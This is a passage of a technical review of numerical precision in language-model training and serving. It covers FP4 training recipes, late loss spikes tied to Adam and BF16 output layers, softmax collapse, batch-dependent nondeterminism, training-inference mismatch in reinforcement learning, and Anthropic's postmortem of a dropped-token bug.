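- Four Over Six lets each block map its largest number to 4 or to 6. If a block contains 6 and 5, mapping 6 to itself forces 5 to become 4 or 6. Mapping 6 to 4 turns 5 into 3.33, which FP4 stores as 3, or 4.5 after scaling back.
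- MS-EDEN, which *Quartet II* (2026) introduced, rounds gradients without bias but with less noise than stochastic rounding.

The table shows how much higher the training loss was than with BF16 after 1 trillion tokens. Both recipes kept the last 15% of layers in BF16.

| Model | NVIDIA's 2025 recipe | Mosaic |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion weights | about 1.4% | just under 1.2% |
| 32 billion weights, mixture of experts | about 1.2% | just under 0.81% |

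If the BF16 loss were 2.00, a 1.2% gap would raise it to 2.024. Repeated runs of the older recipe differed by at most 0.06%, so chance is unlikely to explain the improvement. Its practical value is less clear, because most differences between the two recipes on exam, mathematics and coding tests were within the noise, and Agrusa and colleagues gave no BF16 scores for comparison.

Keeping layers in BF16 mattered more than the choice of rounding method. With every layer of the 8-billion-weight model in NVFP4, training diverged after 300 billion tokens, even with the Mosaic recipe. With the last layers of the larger model in BF16, the rounding methods tested in the gradient calculation were indistinguishable.

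Short trials would not have revealed this failure and could also have led researchers to choose the wrong recipe. On the mixture-of-experts model, Mosaic stayed ahead of NVIDIA's recipe only after 75 billion tokens, and the rankings of the versions did not settle until well past 150 billion. Agrusa and colleagues suggest that weaker recipes often looked better at first because of chance, including the random choices in the Hadamard transforms, and because some recipes converged faster early on. The gap to BF16 also widened near the end of training, when the learning rate falls, and a short trial would end before that phase.

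*Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) also found that removing Hadamard transforms or stochastic rounding made training worse. Its ablation ran for only 60 billion tokens, so it supports using these methods but is weak evidence about which matters most.

The need for BF16 layers may depend on the model. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) describes a 4-billion-weight model that trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4, including in its first and last layers. Its developers switched to BF16 for the final phase, just as the learning rate began to fall, which avoided 4-bit rounding in the phase where Agrusa and colleagues saw the gap widen. The model also has an unusual design with extra normalisation. Training was about 20% faster in NVFP4 than in BF16.

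### How the fixes score on the four tests

Equal tuning means something slightly different here, because the natural baseline is the same run with more precise numbers.

| Fix | Fair comparison | Reproduced by others | Larger scale | Published training runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 master weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Standard practice |
| Loss scaling, for FP16 | Yes | Partly, since FP16 often stayed unstable | Partly | Mostly replaced by BF16 |
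| Block-wise scaling | Yes | Yes | Yes | DeepSeek-V3, in FP8 |
| Stochastic rounding, for FP4 | Yes | Yes | Up to 32 billion weights | Few so far |
| Some layers in BF16, for FP4 | Yes | Disputed by *Dory1.0-4B* | 8 billion weights | Part of NVIDIA's recipe |
| QK normalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes | OLMo 2, Qwen3 |
| QK-Clip | Yes | Yes | Yes | Kimi K2 |
| Qiu and Yao's softmax change | Yes | No, it failed in two other settings | No | None reported |
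| GProj | Yes | Not yet | No | None reported |

FP32 master weights have the best record and mainly require extra memory. QK normalisation comes next because it limits errors from several sources, even when developers haven't found the source. It cannot protect the output layer, which comes after the last attention layer and has its own rounding problems.

Later experiments confirmed Qiu and Yao's explanation that rounding errors with a consistent sign harm training. Their fix may not work in every program, however, because the rounding step that produces these errors differs between programs. Computing the sensitive step at higher precision is safer. According to Chen and colleagues, the developers of Kimi K3 do this by keeping the attention output in FP32 during training.

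## Late loss spikes caused jointly by loss, optimiser and precision

In some training runs, the loss falls as expected until near the end, then stops improving and climbs without recovering. By then, the developers have used most of their compute. In *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes*, Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues (2026) call this a time-bomb spike. They trace it to the combination of cross-entropy loss, the Adam optimiser and a BF16 output layer, none of which causes it alone. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who studied FlashAttention-3.)

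### The loss allows any average logit

The output layer stores a row of weights, called an output embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. A token's logit z is the dot product of its output embedding e and the model's last hidden state h:

z_i = e_i · h

Adding a constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, as it does with attention scores. Logits of 2 and 0 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 102 and 100. Cross-entropy therefore doesn't keep the average logit near zero.

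The loss doesn't push the average embedding away from zero either. The gradient on a token's logit is the token's probability, minus 1 if the token is correct, and the gradient for the token's row is h times that. The probabilities add up to 1, so the gradients add up to zero over the vocabulary. SGD multiplies them all by the same learning rate, which leaves the average embedding where it started. Momentum also preserves the zero sum, because it only averages past gradients.

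### Adam makes the average drift

Adam divides each weight's averaged gradient by √v, the recent size of its gradients, so some rows of the output layer take larger steps than others. Suppose the vocabulary has one common token and two rare ones. In one column of the layer, their averaged gradients are −0.02, 0.01 and 0.01, which add up to zero. If √v is 0.1 for the common token and 0.01 for the rare ones, Adam changes the three weights by +0.2η, −η and −η, where η is the learning rate. The column's mean therefore changes by −0.6η.

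In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam*, Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk (2025) found that v is roughly proportional to how often a token occurs. Word frequencies differ by several orders of magnitude, so the training data also contribute to the drift. In models with 125 million weights, the average embedding had a length of 1.10 after a run of 5 billion tokens and 2.14 after a run of 20 billion. Their modified optimiser, Coupled Adam, uses the average v for every row, which restores the zero sum. It kept the length at 0.11 in the longer run and lowered the loss from 3.03 to 2.97.

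### BF16 erases the differences between large logits

This drift would be harmless in exact arithmetic, because subtracting the average embedding from every row shifts all the logits equally and leaves the probabilities and gradients unchanged. Without weight decay, a model whose average logit is 500 should train exactly like one whose average is zero.

Rounding changes this because BF16 numbers are 4 apart between 512 and 1,024. Suppose two tokens have logits of 1.0 and 1.5, which give probabilities of 0.38 and 0.62. If drift adds 512 to both, the logits become 513 and 513.5. BF16 rounds both to 512, so both probabilities become 0.5. Softmax code subtracts the largest logit only after this rounding, so it can't recover the difference.

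The damage from rounding depends on the ratio of the average logit to the spread of the logits. When the average is 512, gaps of 4 between representable values barely matter if the logits typically differ by 100, but they erase most of the information if the logits typically differ by 2. Chen and colleagues found that the rounding error, relative to the spread, increased with this ratio.

### Which runs failed

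Each model had 404 million weights and trained on 96 billion tokens, about 12 times the compute-optimal amount. Learning rates ranged from 0.0003 to 0.3. The runs had similar loss curves for much of training, but several with high learning rates later developed loss spikes. The logits also grew more at higher learning rates, as expected if each Adam update adds to their drift.

To test the role of precision, the team trained models with 28 million weights on 16 billion tokens and changed only the number format of the output layer. "BF16 mixed" is the usual mixed-precision training, with FP32 master weights. "BF16 true" also stores the output layer's weights and optimiser averages in BF16. The team counted a run as failed if, after its halfway point, three consecutive evaluations had a loss at least 0.01 above the best so far. The table shows how many of five seeds failed, with blanks where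 the team gave no result.

| Output layer | Learning rate 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | | | | | 0 of 5 |
| BF16 mixed | | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| BF16 true | 0 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The comparison between FP32 and BF16 mixed is the most informative. At a learning rate of 0.1, the logits grew in both settings, but only the BF16 mixed runs failed. Their rounding error rose by orders of magnitude before each failure. The extra failures with BF16 true are harder to interpret because, without FP32 master weights, small updates can also be lost to rounding.

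Short trials can miss the problem. Training runs for the 28-million-weight models ranged from 4 to 16 billion tokens, and the shorter ones ended before the serious damage appeared.

### Why skipping bad batches only postpones spikes

Engineers often respond to a loss spike by returning to an earlier saved state and skipping the batches just before the spike. Chen and colleagues tested batch skipping on fast spikes, in which the loss jumps suddenly and often recovers. Fast spikes occurred mainly in models whose normalisation layers had no learned multipliers. Adding multipliers prevented them in all five pairs of runs, but time-bomb spikes still occurred in models with multipliers.

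The text that produced the highest loss in one fast spike was unremarkable. The model had to predict "ery" after "The Command", to make "Commandery". It gave the unrelated word fragment "ible" a logit of 782, and its loss on "ery" was 610. Replacing "Command" with a comma, with "ery" still the target, cut the loss to 12.7.

The team then skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations above the recent average and restored an earlier optimiser state, but more spikes soon followed. A batch can trigger a spike, but the weights and the optimiser's running averages determine whether it does. Skipping the batch doesn't remove the instability, so another batch can still trigger a spike. Google's engineers had seen related evidence when training the language model PaLM, where batches that had preceded a spike caused none when replayed from a different saved state.

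Ignoring the 0.2% of tokens with the highest loss removed the visible spikes, but the model learned less well. The team did not try batch skipping on time-bomb spikes, where it seems even less likely to help because the drift builds up over the whole run.

### Four places to intervene

| Fix | What it changes | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| z-loss | Adds a penalty to the loss when the logits drift | Can still fail at high learning rates |
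| Centring | Subtracts the average output embedding after every update | Can still fail at high learning rates |
| SGD with momentum on the output layer | Preserves the zero sum, so the average does not drift | Needs its own tuning and can learn more slowly |
| FP32 output layer | Leaves the drift but keeps the differences between logits | Slow multiplication and twice the memory for logits |

PaLM's developers introduced z-loss, which adds

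λ·(ln Z)²

to the cross-entropy, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of the logits and λ is usually 0.0001. For logits of 1.0 and 1.5, the penalty is 0.0004. Adding 512 to both raises it to 26.4, although the cross-entropy is unchanged in exact arithmetic. The model can then lower its total loss by moving the logits back towards zero.

Z-loss, centring and SGD each prevented time-bomb spikes in all five seeds of the 28-million-weight models trained in BF16 mixed precision. The methods differed more clearly in a separate test on 404-million-weight models prone to fast spikes. At a learning rate of 0.1, the final loss was 3.16 with z-loss, 3.17 with centring, 3.19 with SGD and 3.30 with unmodified AdamW. At 0.3, SGD reached 3.17, while the other three runs diverged, with final losses between 6.6 and 28.2.

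SGD's advantage depended partly on tuning, since it needed its own learning rate and a momentum of 0.99 instead of the usual 0.9. In the long runs, Chen and colleagues closed much of the gap in loss by also raising AdamW's momentum setting for the output layer to 0.99. But every AdamW version still failed at the highest learning rate, even with z-loss or centring. In BF16-true training, SGD prevented the spike but finished with a noticeably higher loss than runs that used z-loss or centring.

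In *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026) proposed centring and compared it with other fixes on models of 16 to 221 million weights. They measured how far the loss rose above its best value, on average, across seven learning rates. For the largest model, this was 0.41 with no fix, 0.25 with weight decay, 0.11 with z-loss, 0.07 with soft-capping and 0.06 with centring. Soft-capping, which Google used in its Gemma 2 models, replaces each logit z with 30·tanh(z/30), so no logit can exceed 30.

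Chen and colleagues independently confirmed that centring helps, but not that it beats z-loss. In their 404-million-weight models, training at a learning rate of 0.21 remained stable with z-loss but not with centring. Z-loss also has the better record in published training runs, including OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. The largest test of SGD on the output layer was a single run of a 1.4-billion-weight model in the fast-spike experiments. It reached a lower training loss than AdamW, z-loss or centring.

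### Softmax collapse and delayed generalisation

Rounding can also break the zero sum before the optimiser receives the gradient. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues called this softmax collapse in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025). They studied grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples long before it gets new ones right.

Softmax collapse begins when the model becomes very confident in the correct answer. Suppose the correct logit is 9 and two others are −9. The exact gradients are −3 × 10⁻⁸ for the correct logit and +1.5 × 10⁻⁸ for each of the others. Standard code computes the correct answer's probability in FP32, rounds it to 1, then subtracts 1 to get a gradient of zero. The other two gradients stay nonzero because the code doesn't add them to 1. The gradients now sum to 3 × 10⁻⁸ instead of zero, and the loss no longer pushes the correct logit up. Prieto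 and colleagues found that test accuracy then stopped improving.

StableMax replaces the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps ordinary softmax but rearranges the calculation to preserve the small terms. On a small arithmetic task, networks trained with weight decay reached an average test accuracy of 94.3% with standard FP32 code, 97.3% with StableMax and 100% with the rearranged version.

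Maaz (2026), in *Property-Based Testing for Robust Softmax and Cross-Entropy*, found that the first published code for this correction could return undefined gradients for extreme logits, and supplied a fix. Barron and colleagues' experiments used different code that did not have this fault.

### Slingshot spikes

Softmax collapse can also cause slingshot spikes, a repeating pattern in which the loss stays near zero, jumps and recovers. In *Grokking or Glitching?* (May 2026), Liu, Cao and colleagues showed that computing only the loss in 64-bit precision (FP64) removed these spikes. Subtracting the average logit gradient from each logit's gradient, so that the gradients again sum to zero, also removed them.

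The jump itself comes from Adam. During softmax collapse the gradients are tiny, so v shrinks. When the correct answer's gradient returns for some examples, Adam divides it by a √v that is still very small. Liu and colleagues calculated a typical update of 4 × 10⁻⁴ at that moment, about 40 times the size just before, and their measurements matched.

Barron and colleagues found that Adam's constant ε can determine whether the spikes occur. With weight decay, the correct logit's lead over the others stops growing at about ln(1/ε). The usual ε of 10⁻⁸ puts this limit at 18.4, above the lead of 16.6 at which FP32 softmax collapses. An ε of 10⁻⁷ lowers the limit to 16.1, and standard code then trains without spikes.

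The spikes can appear helpful, but they don't always improve test accuracy. In one of Liu and colleagues' tasks, test accuracy rose with each spike and eventually reached 100%. In one of Barron and colleagues' experiments without weight decay, a spike cut test accuracy from 61% to 23%, while the run with the corrected calculation reached 85%. Barron and colleagues suggest that some networks benefit because each spike enlarges the weights, which makes later updates relatively smaller, much like lowering the learning rate.

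Slingshot spikes and time-bomb spikes are different failures, although the same corrections can affect both. When Liu and colleagues trained a language model with 110 million weights, about 4,000 of the 130,000 tokens in each step had a loss of exactly zero, but no slingshot spikes appeared. Computing the loss in FP64 did not stop the average logit from drifting. It reached 498, compared with 183 in FP32.

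Chen and colleagues tested the correction from Barron and colleagues on time-bomb spikes. With BF16 true, the correction delayed the failure, but training still failed on all five seeds. With BF16 mixed, training did not fail on any seed within 16 billion tokens, although the logits and rounding errors kept growing. Rounding in the loss calculation may therefore contribute to time-bomb spikes, alongside rounding of the logits.

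### What "the cause" means here

Stollenwerk and colleagues say that z-loss treats a symptom, while centring treats the cause, the shared shift of the output embeddings. But they also prove that centring has no effect on the probabilities or gradients in exact arithmetic, so the shift can cause failure only when rounding makes it harmful. Centring, too, arguably treats a symptom, because it removes the shift after each Adam update but does not prevent Adam from creating it.

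In the 28-million-weight models, training failure at a learning rate of 0.1 depended on both the optimiser and the precision of the output layer. Adam with a BF16 output layer failed in every seed. Replacing Adam with SGD on that layer prevented the failure, and so did replacing BF16 with FP32. An ablation of either choice alone would therefore seem to identify that choice as the cause.

Chen and colleagues argue that z-loss, centring and SGD all work by limiting rounding error. Rounding error stayed low with all three, but this is weak evidence on its own, because any method that keeps logits small also keeps their rounding errors small. The FP32 runs support the claim better, because training remained stable even though the logits kept growing. Developers mainly need to know which fix works over the widest range of settings with acceptable drawbacks.

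### Small models at raised learning rates

Chen and colleagues deliberately made failures more likely. They used high learning rates, no weight decay and, for the time-bomb experiments, a small batch size, because early tests had shown that spikes came sooner with smaller batches and later with weight decay. With the usual BF16 mixed format, none of the 28-million-weight models failed at a learning rate of 0.01 or below. The experiments show how the failure can happen, but not how often it happens in commercial training runs.

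Researchers have commonly used small models at high learning rates as substitutes for large ones since Wortsman and colleagues reported in 2023 that they reproduce instabilities seen at scale. Liu and colleagues could not reproduce one of those instabilities, a drift of the logits towards minus infinity, even with software based on the same code. They suspect that the drift depends on running the programming library JAX on Google's TPU chips. Chen and colleagues saw time-bomb spikes in 404-million-weight models using JAX on NVIDIA chips, so these spikes do not require TPUs. Repeating the experiment in PyTorch, the other main library, would show whether the spikes depend on JAX.

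Many developers now train commercial models on far more tokens than is compute-optimal, which gives the drift longer to build up and is a reason to take the result seriously. Coarser number formats could also make a smaller drift harmful. Chen and colleagues did not test FP8, whose E4M3 version has gaps between neighbouring numbers 16 times as wide as BF16's at the same magnitude.

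## Precision mismatches in reinforcement learning and deployment

Two programs can run the same weights on the same prompt and still calculate different token probabilities. The differences are usually tiny, but they can change an answer or shift a benchmark score. In reinforcement learning they can contribute to the collapse of a training run.

### Why the same weights give different probabilities

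A computer rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with the numbers 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. In BF16, adding the two small numbers first and then 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds to 1.0078. Adding 0.0016 to 1 first gives 1.0016, which rounds to 1, and then adding 0.0027 leaves the total at 1. In FP32, both orders give the same result.

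Language models add up thousands of terms at a time. On a graphics chip, small programs called kernels divide this work among many cores. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Thinking Machines Lab repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip and got exactly the same numbers every time. This is evidence against the common explanation that results vary because cores finish in an unpredictable order.

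The company traces most of the variation to batch size, the number of requests a server processes together. In a large batch, each core can calculate whole sums. In a small batch, that would leave some cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and combines the parts, which changes the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

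Yuan and colleagues also found that the top token's probability tended to vary more with four chips than with two, and slightly more on NVIDIA's A100 chips than on its L40S chips. These effects were largest in BF16.

### How one token changes the rest of an answer

With greedy decoding, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same answer. This can fail when two tokens have similar probabilities. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the software picked "have" instead, and every later token then depended on a different text.

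The lead in the first run corresponds to a logit difference of 0.125, which is the gap between neighbouring BF16 numbers from 16 to 32. Rounding one logit a step differently would therefore be enough to create the tie.

Rounding is more likely to change at least one token in a long answer than in a short one. If it changes one token in 10,000 on average, an answer of 200 tokens has a 2% chance of being affected and an answer of 10,000 tokens has a 63% chance. When Yuan and colleagues gave a reasoning model the same mathematics problems on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, more than 90% of its answers diverged with BF16 at some point, compared with 2.2% with FP32.

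Near-ties between tokens remain unpredictable even in FP32. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt. Most changes vanished through rounding in the early layers, but a few grew as they passed through the network. The team then adjusted a prompt until two tokens were almost tied and tested a grid of changes around it, spaced about a ten-billionth apart. Neighbouring points on the grid produced different winning tokens about 16% of the time. Because the team created the near-tie deliberately, the experiment does not show how often near-ties occur in ordinary use.

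### Effects on benchmark scores

The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy, in percentage points, across Yuan and colleagues' 12 set-ups. All runs used greedy decoding. AIME'24 is a 30-problem mathematics competition, and MATH500 is a larger set of mathematics problems.

| Model | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
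| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 across 12 scores means that the best and worst set-ups differed by at least six of the 30 problems, or 20 percentage points. The much smaller figures for MATH500 suggest that the size of the test matters as much as the number format.

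Averaging more answers per problem also reduces the variation between set-ups. When the first model in the table sampled its answers at random in BF16, the standard deviation across six set-ups fell from 1.7 points with 16 answers per problem to 0.4 with 64. With 64 answers, FP32 was no steadier than BF16. A team that can't generate that many answers can use FP32 instead, but FP32 takes about twice the memory and time.

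Yuan and colleagues propose a compromise called LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts them to FP32 just before each multiplication. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32.

### Batch-invariant kernels

Thinking Machines Lab addresses this with kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A forum summary of *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt gave 80 different answers with ordinary kernels and only one with batch-invariant kernels. The developers of SGLang, a widely used text-generation program, have since adopted the method, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

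The main drawback of a fixed order is that it prevents kernels from using the fastest method for each batch size, which makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower. *LLM-42* (2026) describes a worse case, in which 11 requests shared a server and only one needed a repeatable answer. But the whole batch had to use the slower kernels, and tokens generated per second fell by 56%.

Several methods with less overhead have followed. The LLM-42 system generates text with ordinary kernels and then checks every token, while *MarginGate* (2026) checks a token only when its lead over the next most likely token is small. *CoRun* (2026) pads requests so that the kernels always work on inputs of the same shape. Its answers were identical for all 32 test prompts on each of three models, but each answer was at most eight tokens long, too short for many differences to appear.

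Batch-invariant kernels can still give different results on different types of chip. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) proposes building them only from a standardised multiply-and-add operation that all the chips round the same way.

### Training-inference mismatch

These small differences are more serious in reinforcement learning, where a model trains on its own scored answers. Generating answers is slow, so developers use a fast text-generation program, the sampler, to write them and separate software, the trainer, to compute the gradients. Both run the same weights but give the same token slightly different probabilities, a discrepancy called the training-inference mismatch.

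Let π(y) be the probability that the trainer gives to an answer y, and μ(y) the probability that the sampler gives to it. The correct gradient is

average over answers drawn from π of: R(y) · ∇ ln π(y)

where R(y) is the reward and ∇ ln π(y) is the direction in which to change the weights to make y more likely. The answers actually come from μ, so they appear in the wrong proportions. If π(y) is 0.5 and μ(y) is 0.6, the answer appears about 60 times in 100 samples instead of 50 and has too much influence.

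Importance sampling corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). In the example the ratio is 0.83, so 60 appearances count as 50. GRPO, the method from the section on preference feedback, normally uses a different ratio, the trainer's current probability for a token divided by the trainer's earlier one. This ratio cannot correct the mismatch because it doesn't include the sampler's probability.

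The correct ratio for a whole answer is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so it can be large even when each token's ratio is close to 1. If each of 2,000 tokens has a ratio of 1.001, the ratio for the answer is 1.001²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 7.4, and a few such answers can dominate a training step. Developers therefore cap large ratios or discard the answers that have them, which makes the gradients less noisy but brings back some of the bias.

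Batch-invariant kernels make the sampler's results repeatable, but they alone do not make those results match the trainer's. Matching the two programs operation by operation has shown promising results, but it takes a lot of work and may have to be redone for other software or models.

### The case against BF16

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, argue that BF16 is the root cause of the mismatch. FP16 has three more fraction bits, so at the same magnitude its numbers are 2³ = 8 times closer together, and small differences between the training and inference programs cause smaller rounding differences. BF16 has a wider range, but they consider this less important once pretraining has settled the size of a model's weights and activations.

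The first measurement of the mismatch involved no training. A reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights answered competition problems, and the trainer then recalculated the probabilities of its answers. The mismatch over whole answers was about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in BF16.

The training experiments used 1,460 mathematics problems that the model initially solved between 20% and 80% of the time. Because the model could already solve each problem some of the time, a sound training method should bring its accuracy on them close to 100%. The experiments were run in two training programs, VeRL and Oat.

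| Method | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | BF16 | 73% in VeRL, 84% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO, capped ratio for each token | BF16 | 82% in VeRL, 88% in Oat | Collapsed |
| GRPO, whole-answer ratio, large ones discarded | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| Plain importance sampling | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

The mismatch grew before each collapse. In FP16, all the methods performed about equally well, which suggests that the elaborate corrections mainly compensated for BF16.

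One ablation gives the most direct evidence that the mismatch contributes to the collapse. The team kept the trainer in BF16 and changed only the sampler, from BF16 to FP32. Training remained stable, but generating answers took nearly three times as long. Using FP16 in both the trainer and the sampler gave better results with no loss of speed.

FP16 also did better in tests on other models, including one with 14 billion weights and a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion. Qi and colleagues do not claim that FP16 is always the best choice. Its narrow range could cause overflow in extremely large models, and it needs the loss scaling described in the section on low-precision training.

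### The case for a lower learning rate

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, found that FP16 does not always prevent accuracy from collapsing during training. When they trained Qwen3-4B-Base in BF16 on about 13,000 mathematics problems, accuracy collapsed after about 300 steps, just as the mismatch surged. A run in FP16 collapsed in a similar way.

Lowering the learning rate from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁷ suppressed the mismatch. Smaller updates should not have had this effect if the mismatch were only a fixed amount of rounding noise. Zhang and colleagues suggest that training moves the weights into regions where the loss is sharply curved and small numerical differences grow, but they did not test this explanation.

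They lower the learning rate only when the answers suddenly become longer, because a low rate from the start would waste time. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that the error in the gradient is at most C·T², where T is the length of the answer and C depends on the mismatch per token. Doubling the length quadruples the bound. In the experiments, the average answer grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000 at around step 100.

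The schedule halves the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. Each interval is about 1.8 times the number of steps before this surge occurs. For the 4-billion-weight model, the surge came at about step 110. Halving the rate every 125 or 204 steps prevented the collapse, but an interval of 250 steps only delayed it. The schedule also stabilised the FP16 run and a model with 8 billion weights. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so it may not suit others.

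The two teams' results are compatible if rounding and large updates cause the collapse together, just as the time-bomb spikes in the previous section had joint causes. Rounding creates the mismatch, and large updates can move the model to weights where the mismatch grows. Reducing either one can then prevent a collapse, though neither fix will necessarily work in every run.

The two groups also got different results from importance sampling. Capping the ratio for each token failed in Qi and colleagues' BF16 runs, but it was the only such correction that prevented a collapse in Zhang and colleagues' runs. The groups used different models and problems, and Qi and colleagues made four updates from each batch of answers, while Zhang and colleagues made one. These experiments are not enough to recommend any single correction.

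### Updates that reach the sampler late

Rounding also affects how the sampler gets its weights. Gao and Gao (2026), in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, examined this step:

1. The optimiser adds each update to the FP32 master weights, which keep it.
2. The software rounds the master weights to the nearest BF16 numbers and sends this copy to the sampler.
3. The sampler writes the next answers with the BF16 copy.

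Precision is lost in step 2. Near 0.02, BF16 numbers are 0.00012 apart. Suppose a weight starts at the BF16 number 0.0200195 and the optimiser adds 0.000001. The master weight becomes 0.0200205, but the nearest BF16 number is still 0.0200195, so the sampler's copy does not change. After 62 such updates, the master weight passes the halfway point to the next BF16 number, and the copy jumps by 0.00012.

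"Discards" in the paper's title is therefore too strong, because most updates are only delayed. On Qwen3-1.7B with a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, only 0.4–0.5% of the sampler's weights changed at each step, and the sampler was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. If the learning rate falls towards zero, though, some updates may never reach the sampler.

The delay can have a large effect on accuracy. In one test on 64 logic puzzles, a single optimiser step raised an FP32 sampler's accuracy from 17% to 84%, while a BF16 sampler stayed at 19% through three steps.

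The usual checks cannot detect this delay because they compare the sampler's probabilities with the trainer's, and the trainer also rounds the weights to BF16 before calculating its own. Both sets of probabilities therefore leave out the same updates. The average difference between their log-probabilities stayed near 0.01 per token, while the difference between the master weights and the sampler's copy grew to between 0.10 and 0.45.

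This complicates the advice to lower the learning rate. Smaller updates reduce the mismatch that Zhang and colleagues measured, but they also take longer to change the sampler's weights. Using FP16 for the sampler makes the gaps between representable values eight times smaller but doesn't remove them.

Gao and Gao's fix, Fair Cast, uses stochastic rounding for the copy, so in the example an update of 0.000001 changes the chance of rounding up by 0.8 percentage points. It also makes the trainer compute its loss with exactly the same copy that the sampler uses. Both parts are necessary, and stochastic rounding alone made training collapse in several runs.

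In 25 pairs of runs on models with up to 4 billion weights, Fair Cast beat ordinary rounding by more than one point in 18, finished within a point of it in six and finished behind it in one. The average gain was 6.1 points, and the largest was on logic puzzles with long answers, where accuracy averaged 57% with Fair Cast and 33% with ordinary rounding. However, one of the four Fair Cast runs on these puzzles fell to 34% near the end.

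Fair Cast did worse in only one pair, scoring 52% against 67% on a task that involved working out rules for changing lists. The model had quickly learned to answer without reasoning. In the other run, the delay had apparently prevented this by smoothing changes to the sampler. Exporting a moving average of the weights restored the smoothing and raised Fair Cast's score to 71%.

Many of the comparisons used only one random seed, and all of them used the same training software. The arithmetic behind the delay is easy to check, but the size of the benefit needs independent tests on larger models.

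### Quantising a finished model

Developers often quantise a finished model, which means storing it with fewer bits so that it runs faster and uses less memory. Because the sampler's weights are delayed, the result can depend on which copy of the weights developers start from. Gao and Gao saved the FP32 master weights after reinforcement learning and converted them in four ways. HumanEval+ tests programming, and Countdown asks for an arithmetic expression that reaches a target number.

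| Training and test | BF16 | FP16 | FP8, made from BF16 | FP8, made from FP16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rounding, HumanEval+ | 58.5% | 16.5% | 60.4% | 28.1% |
| Ordinary rounding, Countdown | 21.9% | 10.2% | 20.3% | 10.2% |
| Fair Cast, HumanEval+ | 64.6% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 61.0% |

Going from BF16 to 8 bits changed the scores by less than four points, or about six of HumanEval+'s 164 problems. FP16 is more precise than BF16, yet the FP16 version of the first model lost 42 points. It contained small updates that the BF16 sampler had never used, so the rewards had not reflected their effect. Its answers also averaged 1,679 tokens, compared with 344.

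A developer who trains with ordinary rounding should therefore quantise the BF16 copy, or test the model again after any other conversion. These tests use short prompts and include no harmful requests, so they don't show whether 8-bit storage affects work with long documents or weakens safety training. They also don't cover 4-bit formats.

Rounding can also undo fine-tuning in ternary models, whose weights can take only three values. Gao and Gao cite 2026 work by Sahai, Raj and Srivastava in which converting the weights to BF16 for export could erase most of the gain from fine-tuning at a low learning rate. Stochastic rounding recovered the gain.

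### The dropped token at Anthropic

Mismatched numerical formats can also cause faults in a commercial service. In August and early September 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models got noticeably worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three bugs. One sent requests to the wrong servers, another was a faulty server setting, and the third arose from an attempt to fix a precision fault.

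That fault affected Claude on Google's TPU chips. The models calculated next-token probabilities in BF16, but the compiler, which translates the program into instructions for the chip, could convert some operations to FP32 to make them faster. Operations that should have identified the same token as most probable then ran at different precisions, and sometimes that token disappeared from the list of candidates.

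As a simplified example, suppose the top token has a probability of 0.501. One operation finds this maximum in FP32, and another keeps only tokens whose probability is at least as high. If the second operation uses BF16, it rounds the top token's probability to 0.5, which is below 0.501, and removes the token.

In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its software sometimes dropped the most probable token when set to always pick it, and added a workaround. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to correct the precision fault and removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.

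The workaround had also been hiding a compiler bug, so repairing the precision fault led indirectly to the August failure. To save time, the software used an approximate method of finding the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to make mistakes only among unlikely tokens, but the bug made it return completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model settings.

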